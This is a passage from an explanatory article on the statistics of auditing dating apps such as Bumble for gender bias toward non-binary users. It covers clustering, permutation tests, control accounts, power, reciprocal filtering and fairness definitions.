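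Companies can also use weights to correct for which pairs of users their platform displayed. *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (Kawamura, Udagawa and Tateno, 2025) does this to train fairer recommenders, weighting each displayed pair by one divided by its probability of being displayed. A pair with a 10% chance of display gets a weight of 10, so it also represents similar pairs that the platform left out. A company can estimate these probabilities from records of the pairs it did and did not display. An outside auditor lacks those records, because a test account shows only the profiles that appeared. Even for the company, weighting can't recover pairs that had no chance of being displayed.

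### Repeats, order and when to stop

An app may show the same person more than once. If an account sees 90 men once each and five women twice each, women make up 10 of 100 displays but 5 of 95 people. Counting displays is better for measuring what the user looked at, and counting distinct people is better for measuring how many potential partners the user had. Auditors may also count only people seen by just one of two paired accounts, which changes the denominator again. The Mumbai total of 2,589 profiles may count a woman several times if she appeared on several accounts.

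The order of the profiles also matters. Two accounts might each be shown 20 women among 200 profiles, with all 20 in the first 50 on one account and in the last 50 on the other. Both shares are 10%, but a user who stops after 50 profiles would see 40% women on the first account and none on the second. *FA\*IR* (2017) checks a group's share at every cut-off (the top result, the top two and so on). Geyik and colleagues set a minimum at each cut-off k, equal to the target share times k, rounded down. With a target of 10%, at least one woman should appear by the tenth profile and at least two by the twentieth.

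Swipe apps lack the natural cut-off that search engines often have, such as the end of the first page, so auditors should report shares at several points in the sequence of profiles. Early profiles are useful because the test account's own swipes have had little time to influence them. Later profiles may reflect what the tester liked as much as the gender the account declared.

The order of profiles can also make two accounts' shares differ when the app treats both accounts the same. The tester in the earlier example found 30 women in 100 profiles on one account (30%) and 40 in 400 on the other (10%). Both queues could have had 30 women in the first 100 places and 10 in the next 300. The shares would then differ only because the tester stopped at different points, and comparing the first 100 profiles on each account would have given 30% for both.

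The simplest precaution is to fix in advance how many profiles each account views. Every account then covers the same positions in the queue, and the mean and pooled shares are equal. A fixed length of time is closer to how people use an app. The Valentine's Day visitors in Ofcom's data, for instance, spent an average of 19 minutes looking for a partner that day. But a time limit lets the tester's speed affect the comparison, because faster swipers get further down the queue. Auditors who fix the number of profiles should still run paired accounts at the same hours, since some apps, such as Tinder, favour people who are active at the same time as the user.

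### Profiles that list the wrong gender

The Mumbai interviewees described men who list themselves as women. On an app where most users are men, even a small proportion of men doing this can noticeably inflate the count of women. Suppose an account sees 180 men and 20 women, and 5% of the men list themselves as women. The tester records 29 women instead of 20, a share of 14.5% instead of 10%, and nearly a third of the profiles counted as women belong to men. If 5% of the women listed themselves as men instead, the tester would miss only one woman.

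In general, if w and m are the true shares of women and men, a is the fraction of men listed as women and b the fraction of women listed as men, then

recorded share of women = w(1 − b) + m × a

When both accounts have the same error rates, mislabelling makes a real gap look smaller. If the true shares of women are 10% and 20%, and 5% of the men on each account are listed as women, the recorded shares are 14.5% and 24%. The difference falls only from 10 points to 9.5, but the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.66.

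The error rates may differ, however. If these men also say they are looking for women, as the interviewees believed, a reciprocal filter would show them only to accounts that appear in searches for women, not in searches for men. Mislabelling would then lower the recorded share of men on the women's and non-binary women's accounts in Mumbai and leave the men's and non-binary men's accounts largely unaffected.

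The right gender label to count depends on the audit's purpose. Declared gender is the right label for testing how the software handles the information it has, but users care about who is actually behind the profile. The résumé study in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* estimated each candidate's probability of being male from their first name and kept ambiguous names in the data. Similarly, a dating-app auditor could add 0.3 to the count of women for a profile that seems 70% likely to belong to a man. However, guessing gender from photos introduces its own errors and cannot identify non-binary people, so an auditor who tries it should also report the share based on declared gender.

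### What exposure measures can hide

All these shares and ratios measure exposure, meaning whom a system shows and sometimes how prominently. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, analysed a wide range of fairness measures and found serious flaws in many of them. Some fail in certain cases because they divide by zero. One doesn't account for how often the system recommends an item. Others can't reach the ends of their scales, for instance because there are fewer recommendation slots than items, and some give near-perfect scores even when exposure is very uneven. Rampisela also describes two measures that run from 0 (fairest) to 1. For the same set of systems, one gave scores between 0 and 0.04 and the other between 0.6 and 1.

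The thesis covers exposure measures for individual items but not group measures, which are the closest equivalent to men's and women's shares of a queue. Its results are therefore more a warning for dating-app audits than a direct test of their methods. One reason to prefer a plain share to a composite fairness score is that readers understand its scale.

Averages over groups can also hide large differences between individuals. In one of Rampisela's examples, two hand-picked groups of users received recommendations of similar average quality. The Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality, was only 0.037 between the groups but 0.446 across the 912 individual users. The Mumbai averages could hide similar variation, because two men's accounts with 2% and 28% women have the same mean as two accounts with 15% each. With only ten accounts, the researchers could have published each one's share.

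Exposure measures also don't account for whether the people shown were suitable. Some researchers combine exposure and relevance in a single score, but Rampisela found that several such scores barely respond to changes in either and recommends measuring the two separately. A dating-app auditor can do part of this without access to the app's internal data. If an account sees 100 profiles, 30 of them women, and 10 of those women are outside its age range, the auditor can report that 30% of the profiles were women and 20% were women who fit the user's settings.

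## Telling a real gap from chance

An app will rarely show two accounts exactly the same mix of men and women, even if it ignores declared gender. An auditor therefore has to ask how large a gap chance alone would produce.

Telling a real gap from chance depends more on the number of accounts than on the number of profiles, because researchers assign a gender to each account, not to each profile. Suppose one man's account happens to go live on an evening when many women are active, and its queue contains more women from then on. That single accident affects hundreds of profiles, but a chi-squared test on profiles, like the one Kalra ran on the Mumbai data, treats each profile as separate evidence.

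### How much information the profiles carry

Statisticians describe how alike the observations within a cluster (here, an account) are with the intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), which is the fraction of the total variation that lies between clusters. If ρ is 0, two profiles from the same queue are no more alike in gender than two from different queues. If ρ is 1, every queue contains only one gender. With m profiles per account, clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate by the design effect:

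design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of profiles by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent profiles that would carry the same information. The ten Mumbai accounts went through 2,589 profiles, or about 259 each. With ρ = 0.01, the design effect is about 3.6 and the effective sample size is about 720. With ρ = 0.05, the design effect is about 13.9 and the effective sample size is about 186.

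Both values of ρ are illustrative because the Mumbai studies don't estimate it, but neither is extreme. On an app where 10% of profiles are women, ρ = 0.01 means the underlying share typically varies by about 3 percentage points between accounts, and ρ = 0.05 means about 7 points. In a paired comparison, lasting differences between people cancel out, so the relevant ρ is the one for otherwise identical accounts.

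A test that ignores clustering can mislead badly, as an audit of TikTok shows. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) recorded the view counts of political videos every hour to see whether the platform held back one side. When they treated every hourly reading as independent, the gap between pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian videos had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. When they compared accounts instead, 13 on one side and 12 on the other, the p-value was 0.81. Successive readings of the same video were almost perfectly correlated (ρ = 0.98), so the design effect was about 180 and the 173,050 readings contained only as much information as roughly 960 videos.

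They also shuffled the political labels among the accounts 3,000 times, which removes any real effect. A sound test at the 5% level should then give a significant result about 5% of the time. The account-level test did so in 4% of the shuffles and the pooled test in 95%. The same problem would distort a pooled test in Mumbai, but far less, because profiles on a dating app are much less repetitive than hourly readings of one video.

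### Testing the reported p-value

Nobody can recompute Kalra's p-value of 0.039 without the missing counts, but one can still estimate what p-value the published gaps would produce. The illustrative figures below assume that every account saw 259 profiles, that each group had two accounts, and that the shares of women on the men's and non-binary men's accounts lay on either side of 10%.

If the 9.1% gap is in percentage points, the two shares are about 14.6% and 5.5%. Each group has 518 profiles, so the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 518), or 1.9 points. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z-score of about 4.9. If the gap is relative, it is only 0.9 points and z is about 0.5. Clustering divides z by the square root of the design effect.

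| Meaning of "9.1% higher" | No clustering | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 percentage points | z = 4.9, p ≈ 0.000001 | z = 2.6, p ≈ 0.01 | z = 1.3, p ≈ 0.19 |
| 9.1% in relative terms | z = 0.5, p ≈ 0.64 | z = 0.2, p ≈ 0.80 | z = 0.1, p ≈ 0.90 |

The strength of the evidence ranges from overwhelming to negligible, depending on two facts that the thesis doesn't report. The "no clustering" column is the closest to what Kalra describes, but neither of its p-values is near the reported 0.039. Shares of 19.1% and 10% would give a z of 4.2, which is still far too large for that p-value. The mismatch may arise because the accounts went through very unequal numbers of profiles, or because the test covered all four account types at once. Kalra may instead have entered percentages into the test rather than counts, though this is only a guess. The test would then run as if each group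 had seen exactly 100 profiles, and a gap of 9.1 points would give p ≈ 0.03, which is close to the reported figure.

A table with ten rows, giving the number of men, women and non-binary people shown to each account, would answer most of these questions. Readers could see whether the gap was in points or per cent and whether rerunning the test gives 0.039. They could also see whether every pair showed a gap in the same direction or one unusual account produced the whole average. The table couldn't show how much two identical accounts would have differed, because the researchers didn't run any identical accounts.

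### A test that counts pairs

With so few accounts, a permutation test is a simple way to avoid treating profiles as independent. The auditor reduces each pair to one number, such as the share of women among profiles shown to the man's account minus the share for its non-binary counterpart. If declared gender has no effect, the labels within a pair are interchangeable, so each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The auditor calculates the average difference for every combination of signs. The p-value is the fraction of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

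Suppose five pairs give differences of 14, 11, 9, 8 and 4 points, an average of 9.2. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign the signs. Only two of them, all positive (as observed) and all negative, give an average as far from zero as 9.2, so p = 2/32 = 0.0625. If the last difference had been −4, four assignments would give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one, and p would be 4/32 = 0.125.

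Five pairs therefore cannot produce a two-sided p-value below 0.0625 in this test, however large the gaps are. Six pairs allow 64 assignments and a minimum of 0.031. The Mumbai audit had at most five pairs, and only four if both of the non-binary participant's accounts were declared non-binary, which would raise the minimum to 0.125. Combining the pairs also requires an outcome that means the same for everyone, such as the share of profiles from the other binary gender. Testing the two men's pairs alone would allow four assignments, so the smallest possible p-value would be 0.5.

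The same limit applies to the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences. Liu and colleagues used it on groups of five YouTube bots and marked several changes as significant at the 5% level. With five bots, an exact test can reach that level only if it is one-sided, meaning it tests for a change in one direction chosen beforehand. A paired t-test can give a smaller p-value with five pairs, but it assumes the differences are normally distributed, and five differences are too few to check that.

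The permutation test also depends on the labels being interchangeable. If every participant opened the binary account first and the non-binary one a week later, the test would detect an effect of account age as readily as an effect of gender. Auditors can prevent this by tossing a coin for each pair to decide which account to open first.

### Measuring background variation with control pairs

A control pair is two accounts that are identical in every respect, including declared gender. Any difference between them comes from chance or from something the auditor failed to hold constant. If two men's accounts with the same profile typically differ by 8 points, a 9-point gap between a man's account and a non-binary one is unremarkable.

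*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) used this design to test whether Google and Bing tailored results to a user's gender. The study had one male account, one "other" account and two identical female accounts on each search engine. Every account ran the same 120 searches daily for 30 days, with each search sent from all accounts at the same moment. The difference between the two female accounts gave the background level, and the study found no effect of declared gender beyond it. The design still works, but the data are from 2012 and 2013, so the result is weak evidence about either search engine now.

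They also explain why identical accounts can get different results. A search engine updates its index, its data centres can be out of sync, and it runs A/B tests in which some users get altered results. A/B tests are a particular problem for a dating-app audit because, if the app assigns an account to a trial version for weeks, more swiping on that account will not average out the difference.

Later audits use more copies. In *Scaling up search engine audits*, Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman (2022) ran several machines with different internet addresses under the same conditions to capture variation from unknown sources, and started each search routine simultaneously. In *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, Boeker and Urman (2022) set up 11 control scenarios, each with two identical users who did not interact with their feeds. They calculated a "noise value" from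 these controls and compared each experiment only with a control that matched it, for example in the number of data batches.

Background variation between identical accounts can be large, and it changes over time. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated parts of an earlier audit and measured how similar the hashtags were in the feeds of two identical bots. The average similarity was 10%, compared with 35% in the original study. Across all the control accounts with the same setup, it averaged 11% but ranged from 2% to 28%. A researcher with a single control pair could have measured a value at either end of that range, so an audit needs several control pairs.

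Control pairs are harder to arrange on a dating app than on a search engine, because each person would need at least three accounts with the same face in the same city, and other users might notice or report the duplicates. An auditor could instead randomly assign each participant either a control pair or a pair that differs in gender.

### Many comparisons

A test with a 5% significance threshold gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no real difference. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests on an unbiased system has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one significant result. The Mumbai participants recorded 13 details from each profile, and Kalra compared two pairs of account types on two versions of the app, so there were many chances for a false positive.

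The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With four tests the threshold would be 0.0125, so a p-value of 0.039 would not be significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts k p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its position in the list times 0.05/k. That result and all those before it count as significant. A p-value of 0.039 could be significant as one of four if the other three were also small, but Kalra reports only one p-value.

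In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) audited X with 1,120 accounts based on 14 fictional people. A language model decided how each account behaved, following the same instructions for all accounts based on the same person, while the researchers varied the age, location or gender that X could observe or infer. They signalled gender through the display name. Of 18 average effects, two were significant at the 5% level, one for age and one for location, but neither remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple testing. Gender had no significant effect on any of the six outcomes.

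When Morosini and colleagues looked at each fictional person separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice the 13 expected by chance. Joint tests also indicated that the effects were not all zero. The same change could raise an outcome for one kind of user and lower it for another, so an average near zero doesn't prove that a platform ignores gender. Finding such differences took 20 accounts for each combination of person and condition, and the researchers still call this analysis exploratory.

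Auditors can avoid most of these difficulties by naming one main comparison before they collect any data. They can then report everything else as exploratory.

### Models that keep every profile

Reducing each account to one share discards information such as the order of the profiles. A mixed-effects model keeps it while allowing for clustering. For a gender audit, a basic version is:

log-odds that a profile is a woman = a + b × (account is non-binary) + person effect + account effect

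The coefficient b is the effect of declaring oneself non-binary. The person effect allows for one participant seeing more women than another on both accounts, and the account effect allows for chance events that affect a single queue. A model with only the person effect would still treat the profiles within each account as independent and so overstate the evidence. Auditors can add terms for a profile's position in the queue or the time of day.

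Such a model can't make up for a shortage of accounts, because it has to use the few it has to estimate how much accounts vary. Standard errors adjusted for clustering have a similar weakness. In one of Ibrahim and Girmay's models, a test using such standard errors on 37 accounts gave p = 0.07. They repeated the test with a method designed for small numbers of clusters, which randomly flips the sign of each account's unexplained variation thousands of times, and p rose to 0.22. With ten accounts, the permutation test is easier to defend.

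### Why more accounts help more than more swipes

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. For K pairs with m profiles on each account and a share of women near s, the standard error of the average gap is approximately:

√(2 × s(1 − s) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (mK))

Increasing K shrinks the whole expression, but increasing m soon brings little further benefit because it also raises the design effect. Assuming 10% of profiles are women, the table shows the gap that each design would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. This gap is about 2.8 standard errors.

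| Design | Detectable gap, ρ = 0.01 | Detectable gap, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pairs, 259 profiles per account | 6.2 points | 12.3 points |
| 5 pairs, 518 profiles per account | 5.8 points | 12.1 points |
| 10 pairs, 259 profiles per account | 4.4 points | 8.7 points |
| 20 pairs, 65 profiles per account | 4.2 points | 6.8 points |

Doubling the swipes on five pairs hardly changes the smallest detectable gap, while doubling the pairs cuts it by almost a third. The last design needs about as many swipes in total as the first, but at ρ = 0.05 it can detect a gap little more than half as large. The figures for the five-pair designs are too low, because the formula relies on a normal approximation that is too optimistic for so few pairs.

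Simulations of another kind of audit also show that five observations per group can give a test little power. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) examines audits that repeatedly ask language models to recommend brands. With five runs in each of two conditions, a standard rank test had a power of only 0.15 to 0.19, even when the effect was so large that a run from one condition would beat a run from the other about 74% of the time. The runs were unpaired, and pairing usually increases power, but an audit of this size can easily miss a real bias.

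The extra accounts should preferably belong to new people. If listing their gender as non-binary changes one person's queue by 15 points and another's by 2, more accounts for the first person will only measure that 15-point change more precisely.

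## How a gender gap can arise without biased ranking

A gap too large to be due to chance may still have nothing to do with how the app ranks people. Under a reciprocal filter, an account's eligible pool depends partly on who is willing to see that account, and fewer people may be willing to see a non-binary profile than a man's. An app could then shuffle every queue and still show two paired accounts different shares of women.

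### A city with random ranking

Imagine a city where 880 men and 100 women use a dating app, about the same ratio as among the profiles in the Mumbai audit. (Leaving out the few non-binary users keeps the arithmetic simple.) The app shows profiles in random order, and every test account is open to everyone. The other users have preferences of their own:

| Users | Open to men | Open to women |
|---|---|---|
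| 880 men | 10% (88) | 95% (836) |
| 100 women | 90% (90) | 15% (15) |

The app can show a man's account the 88 men and 90 women who are open to men, so women make up 90 of 178 profiles, or 51%. It can show a woman's account 836 men and 15 women, so women make up 15 of 851, or 2%.

The man opens a second account as non-binary and sets it to appear in men's searches. If a fifth of the 90 women open to men have excluded non-binary people, the app can show this account only 72 women. It can still show all 88 men, so women's share is 72 out of 160, or 45%. That is about 6 points lower than on his first account, a gap in the same direction as the one in Mumbai.

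The result depends on who excludes non-binary people. If a fifth of the women and a fifth of the 88 men do, both groups shrink in proportion and women's share stays at 51%. If only the men do, women's share on the non-binary account rises to 56%, which looks like an advantage even though the account has lost potential matches.

A gap can also appear when nobody excludes anyone. In this city, 792 men want to meet women but not men. Suppose 40 of them also choose to see non-binary people, so the app shows them the non-binary account even though it appears in searches for men. That account's pool becomes 128 men and 90 women. Women's share falls by 9 points to 41%, which an auditor would record as a loss, although the account has gained 40 potential matches.

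### How much exclusion the Mumbai gaps would need

The city's preferences are invented, but the same arithmetic can run backwards from the audit. If women's share of the man's pool is p, and a fraction e of those women exclude non-binary people, the share on the non-binary account is lower by:

e × p(1 − p) / (1 − e × p)

The table shows the value of e that would produce each gap on Bumble's web version. The shares of women are the illustrative ones from earlier: 14.6% on men's accounts and 5.5% on non-binary men's accounts if the gap is in percentage points, or 10.9% and 10% if it is relative. For the other pair, men's share on the non-binary women's accounts is assumed to be 88%.

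| Gap | Who would have to exclude non-binary people | If the gap is in points | If the gap is relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% more women on men's accounts | Women open to men | 66% | 9% |
| 6.8% more men on women's accounts | Men open to women | 60% | 53% |

A small minority of women could account for the first gap only if the 9.1% is a relative figure. On either reading, the second gap would require more than half of the men to exclude non-binary people, and a larger share if some women did too. Exclusion on that scale would be surprising if users had to find a special setting, but not if simply choosing to see "women" left non-binary people out.

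### Could Bumble users exclude non-binary people?

Users' filters could, in principle, create a gender gap without biased ranking. Bumble's help page lists non-binary people as a separate filter option, so a woman can select only men. An older Bumble help text tells non-binary users to fill in a setting called "I'd like to be shown to...". Neither page explains which choice prevails when a woman has selected only men and a non-binary user has asked to appear in searches for men.

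If the app follows the non-binary user's choice, every woman searching for men can see the account, and the two pools should match, as Kalra and colleagues assumed. If it follows the searcher's choice instead, it hides the account from everyone who selected only men, which could easily be most of the women.

The dates are also inconclusive. Business Today (2022) reported in July that Bumble was expanding its gender options and would let either person write first in a match with a non-binary user. Bumble probably added the three-way filter as part of the same changes, which would put it before the audit. But Kalra found that the web version still made non-binary users appear as men or women, so the old and new settings may have overlapped.

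An auditor could resolve this with one more test account. A volunteer would create a woman's profile near the paired accounts, set it to show only men, narrow the age and distance limits, and check whether both the man's profile and its non-binary counterpart appear.

Users can also exclude people one swipe at a time. When Tinder added new gender options in 2016, it let people search for men, women or both, but not for cisgender men only. According to Fortune (2016), a representative of the LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD said that someone not interested in dating a transgender woman could "literally just swipe left". If an app learns from swipes, rejecting one person may also move similar people down the queue.

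This kind of learning can turn a small difference in taste into a large difference in the queue. Suppose an app scores each pair by multiplying the two people's predicted chances of liking each other. The man's account is equally likely to like anyone, and the men and women in his pool each have a 10% chance of liking him. All the scores tie, so men and women are mixed evenly. For the non-binary account, the men's predicted chance stays at 10% but the women's drops to 8%. If the app sorts strictly by score, all 88 men come before the first woman, and a tester who stops after 88 profiles sees no women. On a real app, scores vary between individuals, so the two groups would overlap, but women would still tend to come later.

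### Should paired accounts see the same mix?

Kalra and colleagues expected parity because both accounts in a pair were looking for the same people, but a reciprocal filter also depends on who is looking for those accounts. Their compatibility grid does not include a woman who would date a man but not a non-binary person who appears in men's searches.

In the hypothetical city, the recommendations fail the parity test even though the ranking is random. Passing the test would not show that the ranking is unbiased either, because a ranking that favours women could cancel out an exclusion that removes them.

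Kalra and colleagues could reply that other users' preferences don't excuse the company. In their view, an app that filters out a minority reproduces dominant attitudes, and its recommendations affect how users perceive other people. If so, the app has partly shaped the preferences it enforces. For example, a woman who has never seen a non-binary profile has had little chance to find out whether she would like one.

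The company also chooses how other people's preferences take effect. Bumble made "non-binary people" a separate option in its filter, whereas Tinder offered no equivalent in 2016. A company decides the default setting, whether its software learns from rejections, and how far it generalises from them. In the scoring example, the app lowered the predicted chance for all the women, so it moved the account away from women who had no objection to non-binary people as well as those who did.

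However, there are good reasons to let people filter. Users have a strong claim to decide whom they date, and showing a non-binary person to people who have ruled them out would lead to rejection or abuse more often than to a match. Giving that person an equal share of women in their recommendations would help them little if the additional women always rejected them.

The case for holding the company responsible is stronger when it infers preferences than when users state them. If a woman sets a filter, the app carries out her choice. But if she rejects three non-binary profiles and the app then hides the rest, it has made a decision she didn't ask for, because she may have disliked only those three people. Demographic parity can help detect that non-binary users get a different service, but deciding whether the difference is unfair requires knowing how it arose.

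### Splitting a gap into three parts

A gap between paired accounts can enter at three points. The first is the starting pool, which is everyone who fits the account's own settings. The reciprocal filter then removes people whose settings rule the account out, leaving the eligible pool. Finally, the ranking determines which of the remaining people appear before the tester stops. Tracking the difference between the two accounts' shares from stage to stage shows how much of the gap each stage added.

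The table continues the example of the city, with invented results for the first 100 profiles on each account.

| Women's share of | Man's account | Non-binary account | Gap so far | Added at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pool | 10.2% | 10.2% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Eligible pool | 50.6% | 45.0% | 5.6 points | 5.6 points |
| First 100 profiles | 53% | 43% | 10 points | 4.4 points |

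Chance as well as ranking can affect the gap at the last stage. Drawing 100 profiles at random from each of these pools gives a standard error of about 4.5 points for the difference, so a random order could easily add the final 4.4 points.

Paired accounts should have the same starting pool if testers run them in the same place at the same time with the same settings.

Apps don't always work through the stages in this order. Meta's *Facebook Dating AI system* describes a process that scores profiles by how likely the user is to like them or have a conversation, ranks them, and then removes those that don't fit preferences. Filtering a complete ranked list leaves the same people in the same order as filtering before ranking. But if an app kept only its 500 highest-scoring profiles and then filtered them, the ranking would also affect who was left in the pool.

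Preferences can also act at different stages. Hinge filters out profiles that fail a user's dealbreakers, but uses other preferences only to guide its recommendations. If a user is reluctant to date non-binary people, one app could therefore remove their profiles while another only ranks them lower.

Only the company can see all three stages, but an outsider can learn something by tracking individual profiles. If a woman appears early on the man's account and late on the non-binary one, the difference is due to ranking or chance. If she never appears on the non-binary account before its queue runs out, a filter probably removed her, provided she was still using the app.

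Auditors would have to adjust the settings before trying this on Bumble, which automatically relaxes some filters. A Bumble support page also describes an option called "Show other people if I run out", which can add people outside the user's filters once the queue is empty. The account with the smaller eligible pool would reach these people sooner, which could add to a gap or hide one.

### How identical rules can widen a small gap

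So far, we have treated people's preferences as fixed. In practice, users respond to how much attention they get, and their responses change how much attention others get. *Endogenous drivers of gender disparity in online dating* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this feedback between men and women who initiate contact with each other.

The model has two equally large groups, x and y. Each user has a preferred number of new contacts per week, counting those sent and those received, which the model sets to 1. The average member of x sends contacts at rate rₓ and receives them at rate rᵧ, and the reverse holds for y. The parameter s is the rate of incoming contacts that users expect. When both groups follow the same rule, their rates change as follows:

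drₓ/dt = (1 − rₓ − rᵧ) × |s − rᵧ|

drᵧ/dt = (1 − rₓ − rᵧ) × |s − rₓ|

The first factor sets the direction. Users send more while they have room for more contacts and stop adjusting once their total reaches 1. The second factor sets the speed, so users adjust faster when the attention they get is further from what they expected.

Suppose x happens to send slightly more at the start and everyone receives less than expected. Members of y are closer to their expectations because x contacts them more, so they increase their own activity slowly. Members of x fall further short, so they increase theirs faster. While both rates are below s, the gap u = rₓ − rᵧ obeys du/dt = (1 − rₓ − rᵧ)u, so any gap grows. Once both rates exceed s, the gap shrinks.

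Every point on the line rₓ + rᵧ = 1 is a resting point. Nearly all paths from below end on this line, and whatever gap has built up by then remains. At a balanced resting point, each user receives exactly half of their contacts from others. If people expect more than half (s > 1/2), the balanced path is unstable and a small difference between the groups grows. If they expect less than half (s < 1/2), gaps shrink as the groups approach the line, although a gap that grew earlier may not disappear.

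For a small initial gap u₀ and an initial total Z₀, with both rates starting below s, Tan and colleagues derive the final gap:

final gap = u₀ × (2s − Z₀) / |2s − 1|

If x starts at 0.11 and y at 0.09, then u₀ is 0.02 and Z₀ is 0.2. The formula gives:

| Expected incoming rate, s | Final gap | Change from the initial gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.007 | Shrinks by two-thirds |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | None |
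| 0.6 | 0.10 | Grows fivefold |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | Doubles |

The growth is strongest when s is near one half, where people's expectations are close to what a balanced app would deliver.

Whether the gap shrinks depends on a questionable assumption. Because the speed uses an absolute value, people who receive more attention than expected also send more, as long as they have room to. When Tan and colleagues tested a version in which extra attention makes people send less, the gap grew for every value of s, and one group eventually stopped initiating when s was below one half. They kept the absolute value partly because activity can grow without limit in the alternative.

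Tan and colleagues also ran the model on networks where each user could contact only a few others, which could represent an app's recommendations. On sparse random networks with an average of three links per person, nearly everyone ended up sending either no contacts or all of them. Tan and colleagues suggest that limiting people to small sets of candidates could therefore widen gaps. But they also report that the average gaps between the two groups were very similar to those without a network, so sparse recommendations may increase differences between individuals more than differences between men and women.

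*Feedback dynamics in matching networks drive behavioral differentiation despite overlapping objectives* by Gelastopoulos (2026) applies a similar idea to how choosy people are. There are M men and N women. Men accept a fraction a of the women they meet and want c matches per week, while women accept a fraction b of the men and want d matches. K is the rate at which any particular man and woman meet. If everyone within a group has the same target, the equations are:

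da/dt = r(c − K × N × a × b)

db/dt = r(d − K × M × a × b)

The constant r sets how fast people adjust, and a and b must stay between 0 and 1. People with too few matches become less choosy, and people with too many become choosier. Gelastopoulos proves that unless the two groups want the same total number of matches, the system always settles at a single outcome. If men want more in total (Mc > Nd), they end up accepting everyone, and women accept a fraction d/(KM), or everyone if that exceeds 1.

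With 100 people on each side and K = 1, a man who wants 1.05 matches a week ends up accepting every woman, while a woman who wants 1 accepts one man in a hundred. The split also appeared in simulations where individual targets varied and overlapped heavily. Men's average target was 1.25 and women's was 1, and men ended up accepting 71% of the people they met, compared with 1.4% for women. The effect disappears if people meet so few others that nobody can be choosy.

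Unequal numbers of men and women have the same effect as unequal match targets. In the city of 880 men and 100 women, each woman would have to want 8.8 times as many matches as each man to reverse the pattern. An app that ranked profiles by the chance of a mutual like would learn from this pattern that men accept almost anyone and women hardly anyone. On an account open to both men and women, it might rank men first without using gender as an input. This last inference goes beyond the model, which covers only contact between men and women.

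The ranking software can also create a feedback loop. Apps learn from the pairs they have shown, so someone they rarely show gets few chances to prove popular. Kawamura and colleagues corrected for this with their weighting method, which reduced the inequality of exposure in one simulated dataset from a Gini index of 0.708 to 0.535.

None of these models explains the Mumbai result directly. The two models of user behaviour have no non-binary group, and neither paper fits its equations to records from an app. Tan and colleagues say that their model explains why a small gap grows, but not where it comes from or which group it favours. Testing the model would require tracking how many contacts individual users send, receive and expect over time. The models do show that a large difference between groups is weak evidence of an equally large difference in what people want, or of a rule that treats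 the groups differently.

### Defining fairness when both sides choose

Demographic parity measures only what one user sees. On a dating app, showing a profile to one person also creates an opportunity for the profile's owner, and researchers have proposed definitions of fairness that account for this.

In *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, Tomita and Yokoyama (2026) treat places in other people's queues as a resource to divide, and judge the division by envy-freeness, a standard from economics. A division is envy-free if nobody would prefer another person's share to their own. On a dating app, a user has reason to envy someone of similar popularity who keeps appearing near the top of other people's queues and gets more matches as a result.

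In this model, the chance that A likes B is A's estimated preference for B multiplied by the chance that A looks far enough down the queue to see B. A match requires a like from both. Suppose two people decide independently, each would like the other half the time, and the chance of looking at position k is 1/k. If each is first in the other's queue, the chance of a match is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one is fifth in the other's queue and the other is still first, the chance falls to 0.05. Each account's shown share might be the same in both cases.

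An app that only maximises the total number of matches can leave some users with very few. Tomita and Yokoyama therefore also maximise the product of users' expected matches, known as Nash social welfare. If one user gets 6 matches and another gets 1, the total is higher than if each gets 3 (7 against 6), but the product is lower (6 against 9), so maximising the product leads to the even split. In experiments on simulated data and on records from a Japanese dating platform, their method nearly eliminated envy while keeping the number of matches competitive. Another version lets a company choose how much weight to give each goal.

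Tomita and Yokoyama compare this standard with two others:

- Xia and colleagues use ideas from market equilibrium. They ask whether the system serves groups equally well, whether the people it pairs have similar preferences for each other, and whether demand for users matches supply.
- Do and colleagues line users up from worst off to best off and keep a running total of their benefits, called a generalised Lorenz curve. One ranking beats another if its running total is never lower and is sometimes higher. Benefits of 2 and 2 beat 1 and 3, because the totals are 2 and 4 instead of 1 and 4. Neither 2 and 2 nor 1 and 5 beats the other.

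These definitions can disagree with demographic parity. In the hypothetical city, 18 women exclude non-binary people. If they would never like the non-binary account, its owner gains nothing from appearing in their queues and has no reason to envy the man's account for appearing there. The division can then be envy-free even though the two accounts are shown to different shares of women. If the app also ranks the non-binary account lower in the queues of the 72 women who are open to it, its owner loses chances of being liked and has reason to envy the man's account.

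Envy-freeness separates some of the harm done by ranking from the effect of other people's choices, but it takes those choices as given, including any that come from prejudice. It also relies on the company's estimates of who would like whom. If an app has rarely shown non-binary people to women, its estimates of how many women would like them may be too low, and an unfair queue may then count as fair. An outside auditor can't check those estimates from a test account.

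## Controlling for age, technological literacy, city and behaviour

Testers can also create a gap by swiping differently on the two accounts in a pair, even if the software ignores declared gender.

Kalra and colleagues name four factors that could have affected their results in Mumbai: users' age, their technological literacy, how they approach dating apps, and the city itself. They left analysing these factors to later work. In the thesis, Kalra writes that statistical techniques controlled for confounding variables "where possible", but describes only the chi-squared test, which doesn't adjust for any of the four factors.

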